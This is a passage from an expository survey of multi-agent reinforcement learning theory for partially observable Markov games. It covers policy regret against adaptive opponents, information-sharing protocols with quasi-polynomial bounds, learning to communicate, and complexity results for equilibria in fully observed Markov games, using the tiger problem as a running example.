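The opponent's policy must be a fixed, smooth function of the learner's last m policies. Suppose the opponent has heard a growl from the left and, given the learner's policy, expects the learner to listen with probability 70%. If a change in the learner's policy raises this to 71%, the probability of each of the opponent's actions may change by at most L percentage points, where L is a constant. Arora computes these expectations as if the opponent followed some fixed reference policy, such as acting at random, so that the condition doesn't depend on the behaviour it restricts.

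An opponent who responds optimally to a smoothed estimate of the learner's policy meets the condition. Arora cites a 2025 counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang showing that without such a condition, low policy regret can be impossible even in weakly revealing games.

If two models of the game make different predictions about the state or about what the opponent sees, the difference must also show up in the learner's own observations within κ steps. This condition rules out the game with the circles, where the colours don't affect what the learner sees until the opponent guesses. Finally, the learner needs a class of models that includes the true game and the true response rule, and each model must give every possible record at least some minimum probability.

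Data from one policy would be of little use for another if the learner modelled the game and the opponent together, because the opponent reacts to the change. Arora separates them by writing each step of the learner's prediction as a product of two linear maps:

J = G · W

The world map W predicts what would happen next for each action the opponent might take. The opponent map G weights these predictions by how likely the opponent is to take each action, given its history and the learner's policy. In the tiger problem, W would give separate predictions for when the opponent listens and when it opens a door, and G might weight them 70 to 30. W stays the same when the learner changes its policy, so data collected under every policy improve the same estimate of W.

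The algorithm works in epochs with maximum lengths of 2, 4, 8 episodes and so on. At the start of each epoch, it picks the most optimistic model-policy pair consistent with the data. It plays the policy for m − 1 episodes without recording anything, so that the opponent's behavior can settle, and then begins to collect data. If the data make the optimistic model much less likely than the best-fitting one, the epoch ends early.

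An optimistic learner needs to be able to end epochs early. In Arora's example, the learner has 16 policies and 32,768 episodes. One policy earns ¾ on average and the others ½, but the learner's models allow for averages up to ⅞. The learner therefore prefers any policy it has not tried, since that policy might earn ⅞. If it cannot end epochs early, it plays each new policy for a whole epoch and runs out of episodes before it reaches the best one. In simulations, it lost 0.25 per episode relative to the best policy, compared with 0.10 when it could end epochs early.

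### How far the guarantee goes

Arora's bound on policy regret is roughly H√(Hβ·d·T) + mH log T, where β measures the size of the class of models. The eluder dimension d measures how often a model can fit all the past data and still be badly wrong about a new policy. Arora also proves a lower bound of order √(dT), so the upper bound's growth with T and d cannot be improved. The lower bound leaves open whether the dependence on H and m can be improved. Its proof uses a choice among d slot machines, with visible states and an opponent who always does the same thing, so it does not show how much hidden information or the opponent's reactions increase regret.

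In a tabular game, d can be very large. With ten states, ten steps, three actions and four observations per player, and κ = 2, the main term in Arora's formula is about 2.3 million, even if the players' policies depend only on a few recent observations.

The algorithm is not computationally feasible in general, because at the start of each epoch it must find the best combination of policy and model, which is PSPACE-hard even for a single player and a known model. Using one policy per epoch reduces the number of these searches, but the test for ending an epoch requires refitting the models after every episode. Arora suggests posterior sampling as an alternative, but nobody has proved a bound on its policy regret.

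Arora ran the algorithm on small problems that avoid this search. In one experiment, the learner classified handwritten digits from a very coarse summary of each image, using one of six fixed rules. With only six rules, it did not have to plan over histories, which is the step that makes the general algorithm infeasible. A simulated opponent saw the learner's last four rules and chose more of the digits that those rules got wrong. After 16,384 episodes, the algorithm had a policy regret of about 207 correct answers, compared with 1,844 for the same algorithm without early stopping. A learner that usually played the rule with the best record, but tried a random one 10% of the time, had a regret of 987. That learner changed rules so often that the opponent never settled, which the simulation penalised.

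## Sharing information between players

Players who cannot see the whole state can often share some of what they know. Cars from the same fleet report road conditions to each other, and sensors in a network pool their readings after a short delay. Liu and Zhang (2023; journal version 2026) use such sharing to solve a broad range of POMGs with quasi-polynomial bounds on both computing time and the number of episodes. For a problem of size n, these bounds grow roughly like n to the power of log n, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential.

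The method requires that the players share enough information, that their joint observations be informative about the state, and that what they can infer from the shared information not depend on the policies they followed earlier.

### Common and private information

At each step, the common information c is the part of the players' observations and actions that all of them know. Player i's private information pᵢ is everything else it remembers. The players add some items to the common information at each step and never remove any. A player's new private information depends only on its old private information, its last action and its latest observation.

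A fixed protocol determines which items the players share, regardless of what the items contain. A player therefore can't convey information by choosing when to stay silent. Liu and Zhang study five such protocols, which control theorists had already used.

| Sharing pattern | What all players know | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| One-step delay | every observation and action up to the previous step | each player's latest observation |
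| One-sided delay, two players | the same, plus player 1's latest observation | player 2's latest observation |
| One controller, two players | player 1's observations and past actions at once, and player 2's observations after d steps | player 2's last d observations |
| Uncontrolled state | every observation after d steps | each player's last d observations |
| Full sharing | every observation and past action | nothing |

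In the one-controller pattern, only player 1's actions affect the state. This pattern suits network routing, where packets reach different computers after different delays. In the uncontrolled pattern, no player's actions affect the state, as when several traders respond to the same weather. Engineers use the one-step delay to model power control in wireless networks.

### Sharing and informative observations are both necessary

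The condition on observations is γ-observability, which Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour introduced for a single player in 2007. For some γ above 0, every two beliefs b and b′ about the state must satisfy

‖𝕆b − 𝕆b′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁

at every step, where 𝕆 is the joint emission matrix and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. In words, if two beliefs differ, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fraction γ as much. A sensor that reports the true state with probability γ and a random state otherwise satisfies the condition. Like the weakly revealing condition, it applies to the players' joint observations, so each player on its own may be poorly informed.

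In the tiger problem, γ is 0.7 while both players listen. It falls to about 0.245 once the model includes the state "a door has just opened", in which the growls are noise. An even mixture of "tiger left" and "tiger right" predicts joint observations whose four probabilities each differ from pure noise by 0.1225, or 0.49 in total. The distance between this mixture and certainty that a door has just opened is 2, and 0.49 divided by 2 is 0.245.

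Liu and Zhang prove that computing approximate equilibria is still PSPACE-hard when only one of the two conditions holds, both for teams and for two opponents. Both parts of the proof add an idle player to an arbitrary POMDP.

Sharing all information between players does not remove the difficulty if the observations may be useless. When a POMDP is treated as a game with an idle second player, that player sees nothing and has nothing to share, so finding an equilibrium is still as hard as finding a near-optimal policy for the POMDP.

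Now suppose that the joint observations are informative but the players share nothing. The idle partner now sees the state exactly, like a person in the corridor with night vision who can see the tiger but cannot speak or open a door. The joint observation identifies the state, so γ is 1, its highest possible value. But the person who must choose a door still hears only growls, so the problem is as hard as before.

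If the sighted partner could report what it sees with a one-step delay, the other player would always know where the tiger was one step earlier. Sharing helps here because the sighted partner has useful information to share.

### Beliefs that do not depend on past policies

Without sharing, a player who has heard two growls from the left might believe that the tiger is there with probability 97%, 85% or 50%, depending on what its partner was doing. This dependence is what stops backward induction. With a one-step delay, it disappears. All players know every earlier action, so they can all compute the same belief b about the state with Bayes' rule. The only private items are the latest observations, whose probabilities depend only on the state:

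P(s, o | c) = b(s | c) · 𝕆(o | s)

No policy appears in this formula. Liu and Zhang require beliefs to be independent of the policy in general. If two joint policies can both lead to the common information c, the probabilities of the state and the private information given c must be the same under both. Such beliefs are called strategy-independent.

A two-step delay usually breaks this condition because each player's previous action, and the observation that prompted it, are still private. The probability that the tiger has moved since the last shared report then depends on the rule the partner was following. The table therefore includes longer delays only where hidden actions cannot change the state, either because no action affects it or because only one player's actions do and everyone sees them.

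In a team, the coordinator can manage without strategy-independent beliefs because it remembers the prescriptions it has issued. But it then has to plan for every sequence of prescriptions it might have issued, as well as for everything the players might have shared. If beliefs are strategy-independent, it can forget the old prescriptions. The condition also helps when the players are opponents, who don't tell each other which prescriptions they have used.

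Backward induction now runs over the common information. For each value of c, starting at the last step, the computer builds a one-step game in which each player chooses a prescription. If δ is the joint prescription, player i's payoff is

Qᵢ(c, δ) = E[rᵢ(s, a) + Vᵢ(c′)],

where the expectation is over the state, the private information and the resulting actions, and c′ is c plus the newly shared items. The computer finds an equilibrium of this game, records its values as Vᵢ(c) and moves on.

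Suppose both players in the tiger problem have listened twice and face the last step, with a one-step delay in sharing information. Each knows both of the first growls but only its own second growl. If both first growls came from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 97%. The best joint prescription is then to open the right door whatever the second growl was, for an expected reward of 17.9. If the first growls disagreed, the best joint prescription is to listen, for an expected reward of −2. The computer stores the values for these and the other possibilities and uses them when it solves the previous step.

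### Solving the one-step games

A one-step game between prescriptions can be very large. If nobody controls the state, each player gets one of two possible observations per step, and the delay is five steps, then each player's private information can take 2⁵ = 32 values. With three actions, each player has 3³² deterministic prescriptions, about 1.9 × 10¹⁵.

Liu and Zhang avoid listing them by describing a randomised prescription with one probability for each pair of private information and action, which takes only 96 numbers in this example. A player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities when the other players' prescriptions are fixed. Standard learning procedures, in which each player repeatedly adjusts its probabilities towards whatever would have given a higher payoff, can therefore find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

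The procedures find approximate Nash equilibria for teams and for two opponents with opposite rewards. For other games, they find correlated or coarse correlated equilibria, because Nash equilibria are hard to compute even in an ordinary payoff table. The time for the whole backward induction is at most

(largest number of values of c at any step) × a polynomial in S, A, P, H and 1/ε,

where P is the largest number of joint values of the private information.

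### Why the table is still too large

The number of values of c grows exponentially with the horizon if the players share most of what they know. If they share little, P grows exponentially instead. Suppose that every player has perfect recall, so it never forgets its own observations and actions. Common and private information then jointly contain the full history. If C and P are the numbers of their possible values at step h, Liu and Zhang prove that

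C · P ≥ (OA)^(h−1)

for every sharing pattern, where O and A count joint observations and joint actions. The tiger problem has four joint observations and nine joint actions, so at step 10 the product is at least 36⁹, or about 10¹⁴. Changing the protocol only moves items from one factor to the other.

This exact method does not assume that observations are informative, so the hardness result for sharing alone implies that the method is slow on some games.

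### Forgetting old information

Liu and Zhang shorten the table by keeping only the last L steps of common information. The planner computes a belief from this window using Bayes' rule, as if all states had been equally likely L steps ago. The private information is already short in all five patterns, so it is kept in full.

A wrong starting belief matters less and less because observations come from the true state. If the planner's belief differs from the correct one, observability guarantees that the two predict noticeably different observations. On average, what the players then see counts against the wrong belief and moves it towards the correct one. Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi proved in 2022 that for one player the expected error shrinks exponentially with the length of the window. Liu and Zhang use this result for several players, whose shared records play the part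 of a single player's history. The expected error is at most ε if

L ≥ C γ⁻⁴ log(S/ε),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the game.

In the tiger problem, for example, suppose both players listen for ten steps and share every growl they hear, but the planner uses only the last five steps. A belief based on the ten growls from those steps gives the tiger's true position an average probability of about 99.3%. The belief based on all twenty growls is even closer to certainty, so the two beliefs differ by less than one percentage point on average.

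Some histories produce a much larger error. If the first ten growls all came from the left and the last ten split evenly, the full record makes the left side almost certain, while the window gives 50%. But ten growls split evenly less than 1% of the time, so such histories hardly affect the average error. The method depends on averaging because, as Liu and Zhang point out, a window or other summary that is accurate after every possible history may have to be exponentially large, even in observable games.

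An equilibrium of the shortened game is an approximate equilibrium of the original. If the summary misjudges the expected reward by at most εᵣ on average, misjudges the probabilities of newly shared information by at most ε_z, and each one-step game is solved to within εₑ, no player can gain more than

2Hεᵣ + H²ε_z + Hεₑ

by deviating. The factor H² arises because a wrong prediction at any of the H steps can distort the value of all the steps that follow.

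### The quasi-polynomial bounds

If L grows like γ⁻⁴ log(SH/ε), the total error is small enough, and the window has at most about (AO)^L values. For one-step delay, one-sided delay and full sharing, the time to compute an ε-approximate equilibrium is therefore at most

(AO)^(C γ⁻⁴ log(SH/ε)).

For the two patterns with a delay of d steps, the exponent becomes C(γ⁻⁴ log(SH/ε) + d). The bound remains quasi-polynomial if d grows no faster than a power of log H.

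The gain is clearest for long games. In the tiger problem, extending the horizon from 100 steps to 200 multiplies the size of the exact table by more than 10¹⁵⁵. With γ = 0.7 and C = 1, the same extension lengthens the window by about three steps and multiplies the bound by about 31,000.

These bounds are still far too large to explain success on small problems. With γ = 0.245, three states, 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a window of more than 2,000 steps even if C is only 1, which is longer than the game itself. At γ = 0.7 with two states, the window would be 32 steps.

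A polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist under the same conditions. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed that, under standard complexity assumptions, observability is not enough for polynomial-time planning even with one player. A team that shares all its information faces the same problem as one player. Liu and Zhang suggest looking for stronger conditions that would allow polynomial time.

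Their bounds also grow exponentially with the number of players, because A and O count joint actions and joint observations. With ten players who each have three actions and two observations, AO = 60,466,176, so each extra step in the window makes the table that many times larger.

### Learning the game by playing it

If the tables are unknown, a learner can estimate the shortened game from play. The number of episodes and the computing time are then both at most

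(AO)^(C γ⁻⁴ log(SHO/(γε))) · log(1/δ),

where δ is the probability that the algorithm fails. The delayed patterns again add d to the exponent. Like optimistic maximum likelihood, the algorithm relies on self-play.

The learner first finds a set of exploratory policies that together visit the states often enough, and follows each with random actions for the length of the window. From the resulting data, it estimates two tables. One gives the probability of the players' private information given the recent common information. The other gives the probability of the next joint observation given the common information, the private information and the joint action.

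Neither table depends on prescriptions, so the learner can combine the two to predict the effect of any prescription, including ones it has never tried. Testing each prescription separately would take exponentially many episodes. If the learner explores well, situations that appear too rarely to estimate matter little, because other policies rarely reach them either.

The learner builds several candidate models in this way and computes an equilibrium of each. It then plays test episodes to measure how much the players could gain by deviating from each one, and keeps the equilibrium with the smallest gain.

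Liu and Zhang tested their method on the tiger problem. At horizon three it earned 13.06, compared with about 5.2 for the best joint policy without sharing. Two earlier methods that also use common information earned −6, the same as listening three times. Players who tell each other everything they heard after every step can earn at most about 13.0 on average, so the new method is essentially optimal for that amount of information.

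Some researchers have studied how many episodes learning takes, without requiring the computation to be fast. In *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, Altabaa and Yang (2024) represent a game as a directed graph whose arrows show which earlier events influence or inform later ones. They bound the number of episodes in terms of a quantity computed from this graph. The bound covers many patterns of who knows what and when, which control theorists call information structures. But Liu and Zhang point out that the algorithms behind the bound use computationally intractable steps.

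### What a team optimum requires

An equilibrium may be a poor outcome for a team. In the game where A–A and C–C give a reward of 100 and B–B gives 1, the method may stop at B–B. To find the team optimum, the planner must choose the best joint prescription in each one-step game, not just one that no player can improve alone.

This step is NP-hard even for two players. The shared reward is linear in each player's probabilities when the other player's are fixed, but it isn't concave in both together, so a search by gradual improvement can stop at a suboptimal solution. The problem remains NP-hard with a one-step sharing delay and perfect joint observations, because players in a single-step game must act before anyone has shared anything, and the one-step team problem of Tsitsiklis and Athans is a special case.

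Liu and Zhang identify three structures that make the joint choice easy:

- **One controller at a time.** At each step, only one player's action affects the next state, and the rewards are a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. The other players' actions stay private. The value then splits into one part per player, and the planner can maximize each part separately.
- **Nested information.** The players form a chain in which each knows all the private information of those before it. The planner can settle their actions one player at a time, as though a single decision maker were acting repeatedly and learning more each time.
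- **Independent parts.** The state, transitions, observations, rewards and shared information all split into separate parts, one per player.

One-sided delay is an example of nested information. Player 1 has no private information, so its prescription is just an action. Suppose both players have three actions and player 2 has ten possible observations. For each action of player 1, the planner picks player 2's best reply for each observation, which takes 3 × 10 × 3 = 90 comparisons. Trying every joint prescription would take 3 × 3¹⁰ = 177,147 comparisons.

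Four of the five sharing patterns allow a quasi-polynomial algorithm for the team optimum, although the one-controller and uncontrolled patterns also need rewards that add up across players. A one-step delay requires independent parts as well, but its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of players.

### Free and costly messages

If sending messages carries no penalty, a team can share everything as soon as it happens, so it faces an ordinary POMDP. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) proved in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that free communication lowers the complexity of team planning from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. Their model assumes that every message arrives instantly and without error. If the joint observations also identify the state, the team faces an ordinary MDP, which is solvable in polynomial time.

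When messages carry a penalty, the problem is as hard in the worst case as it is without communication, because a large enough penalty makes messages never worth sending. Planners can still find good approximate solutions for some teams. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2008) considers players with independent transitions and observations, like the two robots trying to meet on a grid. Each player follows its own policy until one starts an exchange, which reveals the whole state to both and incurs a single penalty. For each state, the planner chooses a pair of individual policies and the best time to communicate.

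If each robot heads for an assigned goal between exchanges, planning takes time polynomial in the number of states. The two resulting policies may be worse than the team optimum because the planner computes them separately.

### Learning what to communicate

Teams may also have to learn which messages are worth sending. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for Dec-POMDPs. At each step, the players share some information under a fixed baseline protocol, decide what else to share, and then choose their actions. The team maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty for the additional sharing.

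The difficulty depends on the baseline sharing protocol. An information structure is quasi-classical if, whenever one player's action affects another player, the second player knows everything the first knew when it acted. Witsenhausen's problem is not quasi-classical because the first player shifts the number that the second will observe, but the second does not know what the first saw. The ordinary two-player tiger problem is not quasi-classical either, since a player who opens a door changes what its partner hears without revealing the growls it heard before deciding.

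The table shows what Liu, You and Zhang prove when the joint observations are informative.

| Baseline protocol and extra sharing | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Not quasi-classical | PSPACE-hard, even for near-optimal policies |
| Quasi-classical, but players may base the choice of message on private information | NP-hard |
| Quasi-classical, but players may share actions that do not affect the state | NP-hard |
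| Quasi-classical, but the observations of all players except one may fail to distinguish beliefs about the state | PSPACE-hard, even for near-optimal policies |
| Quasi-classical, with none of these problems | quasi-polynomial for several standard protocols |

In the first case, the penalty for sending a message may be so large that the players never send one, which leaves them with the unfavorable baseline. The second and third cases involve signaling. If a player may report a growl only when it comes from the left, its silence is also a message, and the players must agree on what it means. Likewise, the players can use a shared action that has no effect on the state as a code.

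Liu, You and Zhang therefore require players to decide what to share based only on common information. A player may follow the rule "share the next growl if the last two shared growls disagreed", but not "share the next growl if it comes from the left". Players can still share private observations, but an observation's content can't determine whether it is shared.

The solution divides each step into two, one for communication and one for action, which turns the problem into a Dec-POMDP with 2H steps. If a player's earlier knowledge is already common, the planner then adds that player's actions to the common information. This does not raise the best possible reward, because the other players know that player's policy and could work out its actions anyway. After this change, beliefs no longer depend on past policies, so the method that uses a window of recent common information applies. Finally,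 the planner translates the result into policies that do not need the added actions. As with other team optima, the quasi-polynomial bound also requires that the one-step team problems be easy.

An information structure is strictly quasi-classical if players also know the actions that affected them. Liu, You and Zhang prove that, under their conditions, every strictly quasi-classical Dec-POMDP has strategy-independent beliefs. Conversely, a Dec-POMDP with strategy-independent beliefs and perfect recall is strictly quasi-classical, apart from events of probability zero.

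In experiments on the tiger problem, the players shared everything after one step and could share their latest observations sooner for a penalty. Over ten steps, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the team earned 3.31 without the extra sharing. After subtracting penalties, it earned 3.37 when the penalty was 0.1 per shared item and 3.69 when it was 0.01. With full sharing and no penalty, it earned 3.87.

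The results were less tidy in a small grid world, where at ten steps the team earned 0.73 without extra sharing but only 0.15 with free full sharing. Free information cannot lower the best achievable reward, so the drop must come from the learning algorithm.

### Avoiding communication altogether

Jordan and Kamgarpour's method for potential games in which players affect each other only through their rewards needs no communication, even during learning. Each player learns from a window of its own recent observations and actions, so the number of possible windows does not grow with the number of players. In a game with ten players who each have three actions and two observations, lengthening the window by one step multiplies the number of possible windows by 6, compared with 60,466,176 if the window covered all ten players.

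The two methods make almost opposite assumptions about observations. Liu and Zhang assume observability, which requires observations to be informative enough to correct an old belief. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume filter stability, which requires the state to mix quickly and the observations to be noisy, so that no single observation can make two similar beliefs diverge. Filter stability must hold after every history, whereas Liu and Zhang need old information to fade only on average.

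Under filter stability, an equilibrium among policies that use only the last m steps is also an approximate equilibrium among policies that use the whole history. Limiting the window to m steps adds at most 8H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1) to what a player can gain by deviating, where ρ is the fraction by which differences between beliefs shrink at each step. With 100 steps and ρ = 0.5, a window of 21 steps keeps the added gain below 0.1. Each player in the example still has about 7 × 10¹⁵ possible windows of that length, so direct computation is again far from feasible.

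The learning guarantee requires two more assumptions. Every observation must have at least a minimum probability in every state, which the players can arrange by adding a little noise to what they see. The policies the algorithm tries must also visit, often enough, the windows that a best reply would visit. A constant κ measures how well they do so, and the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial only if κ is too. Jordan and Kamgarpour have not identified concrete classes of games in which κ is small, and they leave two-player zero-sum games to future work.

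## Why the theory is thinner than for fully observed Markov games

Every positive result for POMGs so far covers a restricted class of games, and in May 2026 Jordan and Kamgarpour still described the understanding of which POMGs are tractable as limited. Markov games, in which every player sees the state, have theorems that need no such restrictions. But those theorems cover only some goals, and others are intractable even with full observation.

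### Equilibria when every player sees the state

If a Markov game has a finite horizon, backward induction finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. At each state and step, the computer has a table Qᵢ(a) of what each player can expect from each joint action a. It looks for a distribution x over joint actions with

Σₐ x(a) [Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every player i and every action b of that player,

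where (b, a₋ᵢ) is the joint action a with player i's part replaced by b. In words, no player would gain by committing to b in advance. The conditions are linear in x, so this is a linear program. With ten states, ten steps and two players who have three actions each, the computer solves 100 programs, each with nine unknown probabilities.

The resulting policy depends only on the current state and step, yet no player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that uses the whole history of the episode. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) explain in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that if the other players' actions depend only on the current state and step, a deviating player faces an ordinary MDP, where remembering the past does not help.

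Nash equilibria are easy to compute in two-player zero-sum games, but computing them in general is PPAD-hard, even in a game with one step. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding another end of a path in a huge graph, given one end and a short rule for finding each point's neighbours. Another end always exists, as a Nash equilibrium does, but following the path can take exponentially many steps. Most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PSPACE-hardness or NEXP-hardness, because all PPAD problems could be solved in polynomial time if P equalled NP.

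### Learning without trying every joint action

Ten players with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ joint actions in every state, so a learner cannot try them all. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, avoid the problem by having each player estimate only how good each state is for it. When a player reaches state s at step h for the t-th time, it takes an action, receives a reward r, sees the next state s′ and updates its estimate:

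Vₕ(s) ← (1 − αₜ) Vₕ(s) + αₜ (r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bₜ), with αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t).

The weight αₜ gives recent visits more influence because the estimates for later steps improve during learning. The bonus bₜ encourages visits to unfamiliar states and shrinks with each visit.

The player chooses its actions by running a separate "adversarial bandit" algorithm for each combination of state and step. Such an algorithm chooses among a few options whose payoffs may change arbitrarily. Here they change because the other players are learning too, but the player never needs to know what the others did. With 100 states, 20 steps and ten actions, it has 2,000 such problems with ten options each, however many other players there are.

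A final procedure produces the equilibrium, using a random seed that the players share. At each step, the seed picks one of the earlier visits to the current state, and every player follows the rule it used on that visit. The result is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium after about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where A is now the largest number of actions any player has. For a correlated equilibrium, A² replaces A.

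The table compares this bound with others for coarse correlated equilibria, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the source for the methods that use a simulator, in which the learner can try any joint action in any state. The table counts transitions throughout, and each episode contains H of them. The last column is for ten players with ten actions each, 100 states, 20 steps and ε = 1, where an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 20.

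| Method | How it gets data | Transitions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the whole game, then solve it | simulator | SH⁴ × product of all Aᵢ / ε² | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Q-FTRL, an algorithm from 2022 | simulator | SH⁴ × sum of all Aᵢ / ε² | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| V-learning | ordinary play | SH⁶ × largest Aᵢ / ε² | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Lower bound for any method | either | SH⁴ × largest Aᵢ / ε² | 1.6 × 10⁸ |

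*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) proves the lower bound by giving one of two players a single action, so that the other has to solve an MDP alone. V-learning therefore has the best possible dependence on S, A and ε, and its bound exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of H². *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that some algorithm can reach the lower bound.

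Other researchers have applied the same idea to related problems. In *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026), each player's reward depends on its own action and a summary of everyone else's, such as the total traffic on a road, and the bound again depends on H⁵ and the size of the largest action set. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) studies planning for the worst case when the transition probabilities may differ from the estimated ones. Its bound also avoids the product of the players' action set sizes but grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many samples instead of four.

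### Goals that stay hard in full view

Many applications have no natural last step, and a standard model for them is a game that never ends, with discounted rewards. The simplest policy for such a game is stationary, meaning that it prescribes the same behaviour on every visit to a state. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Daskalakis and colleagues proved this for two players who take turns, and Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford independently proved it for many players in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2022).

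Backward induction fails here because there is no last step to start from. This does not matter for two players with opposite rewards, since each one-step table has a unique value and repeated backing up converges to a stationary solution. With other rewards, a table can have several equilibria with different values, and a slight change in the continuation values can switch the choice between them. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) gives a known example in which two players each control one state, with two actions there, and the only stationary Nash equilibrium is randomized. Backing up picks a definite best action at each step, unless there is an exact tie, so it never settles on that equilibrium. The paper also shows that the difficulty is not confined to extreme precision, since with rewards between 0 and 1, finding a stationary Nash equilibrium of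 a two-player, turn-taking game is PPAD-hard for any error below about 0.0006.

Letting the policy change from step to step removes much of the difficulty. Because late rewards count for little, a planner can solve only the early steps, working backwards, and let the players do anything afterwards. For example, it might solve the first 92 steps if each step's reward counts 5% less than the one before. In a game with 50 states, this policy has 4,600 entries per player instead of 50. Daskalakis and colleagues show that players who share a source of randomness can also learn such a policy, and that the number of episodes they need does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

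Cutting the game off after a fixed number of steps can lose the best outcomes, however. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) shows this with a game that ends as soon as anyone defects. Suppose both players earn 3 per step while they cooperate, a lone defector earns 5, and both earn 1 if they defect together. If each step counts two thirds as much as the one before, cooperating forever is worth 9 and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation is an equilibrium. But if the game has a known last step, both players defect at that step, which makes defecting better one step earlier too, and so on back to the start, no matter how long the game is.

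Gan and Majumdar recover such outcomes by letting the policy depend on the whole history. For each state, their algorithm keeps the set of values that the players can be promised from that state on. For a fixed accuracy, discount factor and number of players, it finds a near-optimal correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, if players are allowed a small incentive to disobey. Histories are the source of the difficulty in a POMG, but they are easier to handle in a fully observed game because every player knows the whole history, so a planner can replace it with a list of promised values.

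*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) extended the hardness result to games in which one player controls all the transitions. These games had seemed a promising exception. The earlier proofs used games in which control passes back and forth between players. In those games, every coarse correlated equilibrium yields a Nash equilibrium once each player randomises separately, so the proofs could rely on the hardness of Nash equilibria. With a single controller, however, the two kinds of equilibrium can differ.

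Farina and colleagues instead build a logic circuit into the game. Each wire of the circuit is a state. The player without control is rewarded for matching the controller's action, so it copies the controller. The controller's action does not affect its own immediate reward, only where the game goes next, and the transitions make it prefer the output that the logic gate prescribes. The circuit's outputs feed back into its inputs, and finding consistent values for all the wires is PPAD-complete. The theorem holds with two actions per player and a constant error, provided that no player may gain much by deviating, whatever the starting state. If this is required only on average over starting states, hardness at a constant error depends on an unproven conjecture.

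With a single controller, players can find a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently by ordinary low-regret learning if they share one random seed at the start that selects a complete stationary policy for each of them. The problem is PPAD-hard only if they must draw fresh recommendations at each state without remembering the seed.

Full observation also doesn't make it feasible in general for every player to have low regret. In a one-step game, players who each run a low-regret algorithm approach a coarse correlated equilibrium on average. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee every player low regret in Markov games. If all players had low regret over T episodes, the mixture of their T joint policies would be a coarse correlated equilibrium. A deviating player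 could work out from the others' actions which of the T policies they were following and exploit it, unless the players were already close to a Nash equilibrium. An efficient low-regret algorithm could therefore be used to find Nash equilibria of one-step games efficiently.

The computational result holds for three players even if they know the game. If they do not know it, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of players, even if one program controls them all. V-learning does not contradict this, because its players can have high regret while they learn. Its final policy redraws a rule at every step, so it mixes many more combinations of rules than the players tried.

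The table lists what this means for computing near-equilibria and team optima in Markov games.

| Goal | Finite horizon | Endless game, stationary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Team optimum | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Nash equilibrium, two opponents | polynomial time | polynomial time for a fixed discount factor |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| Nash equilibrium, players take turns | polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
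| Nash equilibrium, in general | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

### The two settings side by side

The comparison with POMGs is sharpest for coarse correlated equilibria of games with a finite horizon, where the fully observed theory is strongest.

| | Markov game | POMG | Tool that is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a policy | one entry per state and step; 20 in a ten-step tiger problem with glass doors | one entry per history; 1,023 with solid doors | a table short enough to write down |
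| What has a value | a state | a distribution over states and all players' histories | backward induction over states |
| Cost of a best response | polynomial, if the others' policies depend only on state and step | PSPACE-hard | the reduction to an MDP |
| Cost of an equilibrium | polynomial | PSPACE-hard, even approximately | one small linear program per state |
| Episodes needed | H⁵S × largest Aᵢ / ε² | exponential in H in general; polynomial if weakly revealing | feedback on each step separately |
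| Separate learning | yes, with a shared seed at the end | proved only for special classes | a state that all players see and can attach their estimates to |

The row on best responses holds only for opponents without memory, because an opponent who remembers the whole episode can simulate a POMDP even in a Markov game. Backward induction produces only opponents without memory, so the theory for Markov games can rely on this easier case.

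V-learning depends on the last row. Its players learn separately, but they all index their estimates by the same state. The final procedure relies on this because the seed picks one earlier visit to that state for all players. In the tiger problem with solid doors, each player could index its estimates only by the growls it heard, so the players would have no common visit to return to.

### What hardness does and does not explain

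General theorems are missing for POMGs because of worst-case hardness. Nash equilibria are intractable in fully observed Markov games too, but theorists could still prove strong results there without further assumptions by using coarse correlated equilibria instead. In POMGs, even coarse correlated equilibria are PSPACE-hard to find.

Hardness doesn't explain why there are so few theorems about special classes of POMGs. Planning for one player in a POMDP is also PSPACE-hard, yet single-player theory is much richer. Under filter stability alone, Jordan and Kamgarpour list guarantees for Q-learning, gradient methods and temporal-difference learning, which resemble methods that practitioners use. They find guarantees for only a few of the many algorithms proposed for POMGs.

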